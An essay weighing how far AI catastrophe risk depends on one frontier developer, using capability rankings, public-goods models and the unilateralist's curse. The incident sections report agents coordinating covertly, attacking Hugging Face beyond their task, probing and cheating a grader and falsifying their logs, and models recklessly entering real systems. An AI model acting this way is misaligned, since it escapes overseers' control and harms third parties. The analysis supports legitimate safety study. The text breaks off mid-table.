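# Does AI safety depend on how one developer behaves?

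## The question and the background it needs

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through their own behavior or through people's use of them. Much of that work happens inside a few companies, which train the most capable models and decide how thoroughly to test them, how well to guard them against theft, and when to withhold one from release. These companies differ in their caution, their goals, and the commercial and political pressure they face.

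Suppose that one of the leading AI firms cut its testing short, left its models easy to steal, and kept training despite warning signs that would once have made it stop. How much would the chance of a catastrophe rise, and what would limit the damage? If the chance would rise steeply, AI safety depends on the behavior of individual companies and the people who run them. If auditors, courts, rival firms or other governments would catch most of the failure, it depends on those companies much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends a great deal on what its developers decide and on how societies govern it. People disagree about how much depends on each.

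A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its *conduct* is what it does about safety through testing, security, restraint and disclosure. The developer sets out part of this conduct in its *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

### Who the frontier developers are

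In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the highest-scoring public models. Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI) are the other American contenders, and the strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, Z.AI and DeepSeek.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's best public model first of 74, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place in mid-November with 62 points, up from its predecessor's 57. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reported that Google's newest model had taken third place with 61. The gap between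 first and third is four points, smaller than the five-point gain between OpenAI's September and November models.

The order also changes quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI. Some of Google's rise since then may be due to a change of tests, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October. At that point, no model led all nine evaluations, and five developers each led at least one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Other testers rank different models first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law.

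Points on an index are hard to interpret, so people usually measure a *lead* by how long one developer is ahead of the next in capability. Leads have become short. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of one widely used index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead up to July 2026 lasted a little over three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

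That last figure is uncertain. Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which was to be an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download and run its trained parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it third in the world, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. By October, Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index, and the best open-weight contender was twelve points behind the leader. The gap had been three points on the old version, and it grew because the new tests were harder on these models. The best model whose weights were already public was 26 points behind.

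A further complication for anyone who wants American companies to slow down is that some Chinese capability comes from American models, for instance through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) therefore argues that the gap that matters is the one that would remain if the American companies slowed, and nobody can read that gap off a ranking.

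The leading AI companies are currently so close in capability that one careful company cannot hold the frontier back for long, because another will reach the same capability within months. The small gap also means that other companies' systems could still help contain what a careless company does.

### Three routes to catastrophe

A *safe trajectory* is a course of AI development that avoids catastrophe by any of three routes.

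**Loss of control** means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that people cannot stop or correct them. Nothing catastrophic has happened, but there has been a small-scale precursor, which Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without being asked to, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and they tried to break into the program that graded their performance. No one was harmed and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

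**Misuse** is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. The usual examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. A would-be attacker can choose among models and needs only one that is capable and poorly safeguarded. Misuse is therefore plausibly a *weakest-link risk*, one whose size depends on the least careful actor because a single failure harms everyone. Loss of control may also be a weakest-link risk.

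**Seizure of power** means that a person or group uses AI to gain control that nobody else can contest. Semafor's summary of an essay Amodei published in January 2026 mentions autocratic states that use AI for repression. The group could also be an AI company. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a hypothetical developer so far ahead that the police and the military can defend themselves only with its systems. If the company has trained those systems to be loyal to its chief executive, the government depends on agents that answer to someone else. The danger here comes from the most capable developer, which can be a threat even if its testing and security are excellent.

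*Recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models in a repeating loop, makes all three routes more pressing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of the range it covers. At the mild end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the far extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei holds that the far extreme does not exist yet, but that AI's growing ability to build AI has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

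The loop could also end the close race between developers. The Planned Obsolescence post points out that when progress is faster, a lead of a few months means a much larger gap in capability. A company slightly ahead when AI takes over most AI research might soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's. How likely this is depends on the speed of the loop, which is uncertain.

These worries motivate the proposals for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. One tool for it is a *waiting period*, a set time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to set this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days.

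### Motive, competence, conduct and outcome

When people ask whether an AI company is "responsible", they tend to mix up four things. *Motive* is why the company acts. *Competence* is whether it can carry out what it intends, which includes knowing which precautions work. *Conduct* is what it does. *Outcome* is what then happens in the world, which also depends on luck and other people's choices.

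A developer with good motives can still make mistakes. Amodei wrote that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, whose founders say they started it to make AI safer. A sincere developer can also misjudge the size of the problem. Amodei believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two and used it to advance alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a developer that sincerely holds Amodei's view could do everything it believes necessary and still fail.

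Selfish motives can produce decent conduct. On September 12, 2026, within nine hours, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that members of Congress were demanding action with midterm elections 51 days away, and that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and called the alternative a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. All four leaders may have been sincere, but whether their companies slow down matters more for safety than whether they do it out of conviction or fear of Congress.

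Motive is also very hard to see from outside. In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Under StanislavKrym's post about the delay, one reader asked whether the company was just presenting a natural break in its schedule as caution. Another answered that someone inside would probably blow the whistle if it were. Neither could settle the question by thinking about Amodei's character, but an outsider with access to the company's training records might be able to. People can inspect conduct, require it and punish its absence, which is a practical reason to concentrate on it.

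So far, outcomes have also been a poor guide to a developer's conduct. The swarm in the OpenAI incident did little damage because its abilities were limited, so anyone who judged by the damage alone would have concluded that nothing was wrong. A developer may also behave faultlessly and still face a catastrophe that a rival caused.

### Two strategies

One strategy is to rely on a responsible developer to lead the field. A careful company with a lead can use some of it to do safety work, and can use its own models to defend against carelessly built ones. It may also set off a *race to the top*, in which its success induces rivals to adopt its safety practices. The reasoning is that if somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, it had better be somebody careful. RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, gave illustrative numbers: if a developer thinks it has an 80% chance of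 getting things right and its rivals have a 60% chance, stopping alone is a bad bet. Much of the strategy's appeal is that it requires no new law or treaty, but it does depend on the developer being right about itself.

The other strategy is to build arrangements that work no matter which developer is ahead. These include binding law, agreed limits on the pace of development, ways for countries to verify each other's compliance, and *embedded evaluators*, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer, nearly equal to an employee's. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, bases the case for such arrangements on the intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It also concedes the main difficulty, that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of development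 across the whole frontier. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

An arrangement is *robust* if the chance of catastrophe changes little when one developer behaves worse. A robust arrangement can still be unsafe. If nobody knows how to control very capable AI, the chance of catastrophe might be high however any single company behaves, and one developer's carelessness would hardly change it. An arrangement can also be robust against one route to catastrophe and weak against another. The Planned Obsolescence post considers keeping several companies level so that none can dominate, but notes that a tighter race leaves each of them less slack for the work that prevents loss of control. Having many safeguards does not by itself make an arrangement robust, because they may be open to *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards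 fail at once for one shared reason, as when every auditor relies on the same flawed test.

Hardly anyone relies on one strategy alone. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company at the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and thinks its example raises other developers' standards, but also wants laws that would bind them all, Anthropic included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse. But he considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and objects that a company racing to set an example also draws its rivals into racing toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Lifland puts more weight on agreements than either the companies or the current state of diplomacy would suggest, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard for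 an international deal. If China's leadership refused, Lifland would have development resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, and a good outcome would again depend on how the leading American developers behaved.

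## How one developer's conduct affects the risk for everyone

How much harm one careless company can do depends on how the companies' safety efforts combine. Economists have studied this question for public goods, such as flood walls, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. They traditionally assumed that individual contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the community gets the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets the largest, as when many people pursue one prize and a single success is enough for all of them.

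Barrett's *Why cooperate?* uses the same categories for the goods that countries supply to each other. A review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of a missile system that one country could build to divert an asteroid, for the benefit of all. Eradicating a disease depends on every country, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the eradication of smallpox may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions roughly add up across countries, so a small country that does nothing hardly changes the total.

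How much one developer's conduct matters depends on the safety problem. Publishing safety research and repairing vulnerable software are roughly additive, since each contribution helps a little. Other problems are best-shot problems, where one developer's success can help everyone. A reliable method for aligning very capable AI would be such a success if its inventor shared it. So would a convincing experiment showing that ordinary training produces models that seek power, because it could change every company's plans. Preventing misuse is plausibly a weakest-link problem, where the risk depends on the least careful developer. Seizure of power fits none of these patterns well, because other developers' good behavior helps little unless they are strong enough to resist the one that is ahead.

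People disagree most about loss of control. If a single runaway AI system could do irreparable harm, the risk depends on the least careful developer. But one careful developer could protect everyone if its AI finds and fixes weaknesses before a runaway system exploits them. Planned Obsolescence predicts that people will rely more and more on AI to protect them from AI, including by patching software and detecting market fraud.

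How much one careless developer endangers everyone depends mainly on whether defense can keep up with attack. Biology is a discouraging case because a pathogen can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine. If attack has the advantage, a careful company gains very little by reaching a capability three months before a careless one. Planned Obsolescence also warns that AI systems trained in similar ways may share faults, and that badly misaligned systems on opposing sides might even cooperate against the people they work for. The danger may also grow over time, because defenders who can survive many failures today might not survive a single failure by a system far more capable than any human.

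One advantage of weakest-link problems is that nobody can rely on the others to do the work, because everyone's safety equals the lowest contribution. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good much less under this rule than when contributions are added together. Underprovision is worst under the best-shot rule, where only the highest contribution counts and each person can hope that somebody else will make it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in experiments.

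This reassurance may not apply well to AI. A developer that thinks the danger is small sees little to lose by being the weak link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that many of AI's potential harms affect third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Once one developer is careless, extra care by its rivals achieves less, so they have less reason to take it.

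### A worked example

Suppose that six developers each have a 0.95 probability of avoiding a catastrophe over some period, and that their failures are independent. The probability that all six avoid one is 0.95⁶, or about 0.735. So even if every developer is fairly careful, the chance that at least one fails is more than one in four.

If one company's probability falls to 0.5, the total drops to 0.387. Making one of the other five perfect would then raise the total only to 0.407, whereas restoring the careless company to 0.95 would bring it back to 0.735, a gain about 17 times as large. Perfecting a careful company helps a little here because any of the six might be the one that fails, whereas it would achieve nothing under Hirshleifer's strict weakest-link rule.

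Outside checks could include inspectors who can halt a dangerous training run or defenders who can contain a runaway system. If these checks stop 80% of failures before they become catastrophic, each careful company's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 5% to 1%, and the careless company's falls from 50% to 10%. The chance that no company causes a catastrophe is then 0.941 when all six are careful and 0.856 when one is careless.

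However, a careless company may also be harder to check, because it might keep poor records or turn inspectors away. If the checks stop only 20% of its failures, it has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the total falls to 0.571.

These figures could be used to measure how robust an arrangement is, by dividing the change in the total by the change in one developer's own probability. The lower this sensitivity, the less the total depends on that developer.

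| Outside checks | All six careful | One careless | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 0.387 | 0.77 |
| Stop 80% of every developer's failures | 0.941 | 0.856 | 0.19 |
| Stop 80%, but only 20% of the careless developer's | 0.941 | 0.571 | 0.82 |

Let *p* be a developer's own probability of avoiding catastrophe and *c* the share of its failures that outside checks stop. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*), and the probability that no developer causes one is the product of 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) over all developers. If *c* stays fixed, a change in one developer's *p* changes this product by that amount multiplied by the developer's own (1 − *c*) and the other developers' terms.

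Good checks therefore lower the sensitivity, but low sensitivity does not by itself mean safety. If all six developers were at 0.5 with no checks, the sensitivity to any one of them would be only 0.03, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be under 2%.

The table's last row is the most worrying. Checks that work on everyone except the careless developer raise the total, but they make it depend slightly more on that developer than it would with no checks, because bad conduct now causes more failures and also defeats the checks. An inspection that a company can refuse may have about this effect.

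The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simplified. It treats failures as independent, but real ones may share a cause. A careless rival may push the others to hurry, which would lower their probabilities too. A careful developer in this example can only avoid doing harm, although a real one might invent something that makes the rest safer. The calculation also omits small accidents, which can frighten people into acting. The example covers a single period. If that period is a year, even the best figure in the table, 0.941, compounds to about 0.55 over ten years.

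### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can also cause a catastrophe by deliberately taking a step that it wrongly believes is good for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a mistake becomes more likely as more actors are able to take the step.

Suppose that *N* developers could each publish the weights of a model that might help people to design pathogens. Each estimates the value of publication to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The true value is *V*, and each estimate equals *V* plus an independent random error, whose cumulative distribution function is *F*. If *V* is negative, the chance that a given developer mistakenly gets a positive estimate is

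p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If the true value is −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one developer acting alone would publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes is about 50% with four developers and about 65% with six.

Nobody in this calculation is selfish or biased. The average of the six estimates would probably be about right, but the decision depends on the highest one. Bostrom and colleagues offer the physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible historical example. Rotblat realized in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German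 threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to call his decision a mistake. They consider Thomas Austin's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 a clearer one.

The accident risk in the worked example would remain even if all the developers had the same beliefs, but the curse would not, because it comes from disagreement about a single act.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence and deliberate. They can also reason that their decision matters only if everyone else has held back, and treat that restraint as evidence against acting. In one version of the calculation, where the possible true values and the errors are equally spread out, a developer should act only if its estimate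 of the action's value exceeds 0.54 with two developers, or 1 with four.

Developers that reason well enough can manage the unilateralist's curse, even without talking to each other. I doubt a company could do this reliably in practice, since it would need to know roughly how many others face the same choice and how good their information is. A company that profits from going ahead also has a motive to dismiss the others' caution.

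The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention United Nations Security Council vetoes and treaties that take effect only once every signatory ratifies them. A pact to slow AI development that required every frontier developer's signature would have this weakness, because the developer who thought least of the pact would decide whether it took effect.

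### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 one developer's failure harmed an outsider. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. The company did not know whose AI was responsible, but five days later OpenAI announced that the AI was its own.

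OpenAI had been testing several models' cybersecurity skills, with reduced safeguards so that it could see their full abilities. A research model that the company did not plan to release did most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass.

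Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. A few coordinated the others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

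Their main purpose was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

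Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent had not been trying to break things and had only simulated its destructive commands to the cloud system. If so, Hugging Face's good luck depended partly, and uncomfortably, on the agents' own caution.

OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team rebuilt it and closed a known hole. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm that led to the discovery until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. These events can be explained without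 a bad motive, because people inside the company had part of the information but it did not reach the people who needed it.

The account of those warnings comes from OpenAI. METR's investigation covered the agents' behavior from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI set that scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where noted. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own inquiry (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

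The incident is also a small test of whether good AI can defend against bad AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with AI, which also helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. But when its staff first gave the attack records to commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on their own machines. Anyone can download that model, including attackers. Safeguards that make models harder to misuse can therefore also block defenders, and the most capable models protect others only if defenders can use them when needed.

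Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." This view suits Delangue, whose company's business is sharing AI openly, but an outsider did catch this attack before OpenAI did.

Other developers soon found similar failures. On July 30 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious. In every case the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.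 Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Another model mistook a real company for its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, but in a fuller assessment it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each of these models worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorized actions on the live internet. According to The Decoder, METR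 has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI is therefore not the only developer whose safeguards can fail. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) say the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That slightly overstates the OpenAI case, because Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and reported it to law enforcement, though the source might have stayed unknown without OpenAI. It does fit Anthropic's incidents, which the company discovered months later by searching its own records. In terms of the worked example, outside checks caught one failure quickly but missed several others.

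### One project or several

Both the worked example and the unilateralist's curse seem to favor having fewer developers. If each developer has a 0.95 probability of avoiding catastrophe and there are no outside checks, the probability that all of them avoid it is 0.857 for three developers, 0.735 for six and 0.599 for ten. The risk of theft follows the same pattern. A hostile state might have a 40% chance of stealing the weights of a single national project. If there were three companies instead, it might have to divide its effort and have only a 25% chance against each, but its chance of stealing from at least one would be 58%. It could do better by concentrating on the company with the weakest security.

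This is the main safety argument for merging frontier development into one project. Such a project could also spend longer inspecting each new model before building the next, because it would have no domestic rival close behind.

The main argument against merging is that whoever controls the project might become too powerful to resist. In the worked example, one project at 0.95 looks much safer than six companies at a combined 0.735, but that advantage would disappear if the merger also created a chance of about 23% that somebody would use the project to seize power. Nobody can estimate that chance well, and people who disagree about centralization often disagree about how large it is.

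Having several developers also means several attempts at alignment, and a success at one can spread to the others. An AI that escapes its developer's control may do less harm if other capable systems still work for people than if it has no equal. The more AI safety resembles a best-shot problem, the more these points matter. But companies tend to guard techniques that give them a commercial advantage, so a solution found at one might not reach the rest in time.

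Some rules can limit a leading developer's power without increasing the number of developers. Planned Obsolescence suggests requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would need to verify compliance with both rules. The access rule would also put the most capable models within reach of more people who might misuse them. The obedience rule seems better to me in this respect, since it constrains the company without giving anyone else a dangerous capability.

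Another option is for several groups to share control of a single project. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a reason to expect this to help. Each group might be willing to put the public in some danger to advance its own aims, such as a political agenda. But a public catastrophe would hurt every group, so when two of them govern a system together, both have a reason to protect the public, while only one group supports each private aim.

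### Control by one person

The same reasoning applies inside a company. When one person controls it, as Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceXAI, colleagues cannot moderate that person's judgment, good or bad, so the company's conduct is probably more variable.

Variation in a developer's conduct is a problem because a developer at 0.95 has much more room to get worse than to improve. An unusually cautious owner can add at most 0.05, while an unusually reckless one can take away 0.50. Variation is not harmful in itself, since in the worked example without checks, a developer equally likely to be at 0.90 or 1.00 is on average exactly as safe as one that is always at 0.95.

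The argument reverses if the normal course of events leads to disaster. If companies run by committee were all at 0.2, for example, an unpredictable owner would have more room to do good than harm. The owner presumably wants to survive as much as anyone does, and one person can stop a training run at once, whereas a board might wait for evidence that convinces most of its members.

How a group makes decisions therefore matters as much as its size. If slowing down requires a majority, ambiguous evidence may never convince enough members. If any member can veto going ahead, the unilateralist's curse applies to blocking, and the group will give up some worthwhile projects. That may be the better mistake when going ahead can't be undone and waiting unnecessarily only delays the project by a few months.

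The companies' records are not enough to show whether control by one person leads to worse conduct, because there are few frontier developers and they differ in too many other ways. Shared control does not guarantee good conduct, since no single person controls OpenAI or Anthropic, and both had serious incidents in 2026.

### Whether reckless developers are too incompetent to matter

A company that is careless about safety may still be competitive enough to endanger others. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about and played down flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still among the largest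 in their industries. The page's AI example is xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while its chatbot was still identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

The three examples show that a developer can be reckless and still succeed technically, which refutes the claim that the problem will resolve itself. They don't show that recklessness usually leads to success, because they were hand-picked and people easily forget the reckless companies that went bankrupt.

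The page goes further and argues that no team using anything like modern methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. If that is right, every developer that tries has a near-zero chance of avoiding one, and the conduct of any single developer hardly affects the total risk. Reducing the risk would require all of them to stop.

On less pessimistic views, the objection has some force, because a careless developer that is a year behind gives everyone else a year to prepare, which is valuable if defense is possible at all. But that developer becomes dangerous once its models can do serious harm, even if they are still behind the frontier. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the July attack soon.

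Danger can also come from incompetence. A badly configured test environment let Claude attack real companies, and OpenAI's agents carried on because a warning never reached the right people. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest-ranked public models in the world.

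## What one careful developer can achieve alone

In the worked example, the best a careful developer could do was to avoid causing a catastrophe itself. People who want a responsible company to lead AI development expect more from it. Selling good models brings in money for safety research. The company can publish its methods and show rivals which precautions are affordable. Its staff gain experience that they can take to other companies or into government, and it can report to the public on what the newest models can do. If it gets several months ahead, it can also use its own models to work on safety problems, at a scale no outside group could match.

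### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders started the company on the theory that a careful developer can make AI safer. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that such a company could make AI less dangerous overall than if the company didn't exist. That is a demanding standard, because Anthropic meets it only if its good influence on other developers outweighs whatever it adds to the race between them.

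Amodei expects Anthropic to influence the industry in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have an incentive to adopt the same practices. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He denies that the race to the top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

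Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

This is plausible, but Amodei's account doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic and thinks its effects are usually good, but he worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice that had little to do with their decision, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

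The safety framework is the best candidate for a practice that spread from one developer to others. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's theory, but governments were also asking companies for safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to publish theirs before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to write one. Anthropic may have shown the others what a framework could look like, but it's hard to tell how many would have written one anyway.

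Training delays fit the theory less well. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Anthropic announced its own delay more than two months later and said that no incident had prompted it. The incident at OpenAI seems to have influenced that company more than any other developer's example did. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay similar to Anthropic's, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The two companies may have been responding to each other, but they were also under the same public pressure.

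Some evidence suggests that customers reward a reputation for safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large corporate customers. However, businesses may not want the same things from a safe model that the public needs. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that behaves predictably and keeps its data private, but much less reason to pay for protection against a foreign government stealing the model.

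Customers may also lose their influence as AI research speeds up. Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a leading company will have growing reasons to keep its best models to itself. Preparing a model for the public takes work that slows the company's own research, and each release could provoke a backlash from workers and governments. The company may also expect far more revenue from reaching superintelligence first than from selling what it has now. If Patel is right, customers will have the least influence over developers when models are most dangerous, and rivals and journalists will know less about what the leader is doing. He proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days.

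A company's example can also influence its rivals through government. Amodei points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic may deserve some of the credit, though by then officials also had the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident to consider.

### Whether a leader speeds everyone up

Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in that a company in the lead can do more to pull others upward, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly but well enough to vindicate the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. He also uses the footnote to argue that if a company can run the race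 to the top from second place, it has less excuse for speeding up the race to superintelligence by trying to be first.

A careful company could avoid much of this problem by never releasing a model more advanced than those its rivals have already released. It would keep most of the income and some of the influence while adding little pressure on others. Anthropic does not currently meet that standard, since its best public model tops the Artificial Analysis index.

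Leading developers also directly help those behind them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to distill or steal. By the same reasoning, a careful American company that pushes ahead also helps Chinese companies advance, particularly if its security is poor.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has accelerated AI. Short leads suggest that the direct effect is modest, because other companies would probably have built similar models within months. The indirect effect could be larger, as investors and executives at other companies spend more and move faster when they see a rival ahead. Short leads also limit the good a careful company can do, because it has only a few months before others catch up.

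### How a company would spend its lead

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they require and how much time they allow for safety work. It also describes a Plan E, in which almost nobody is trying to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who supports it | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
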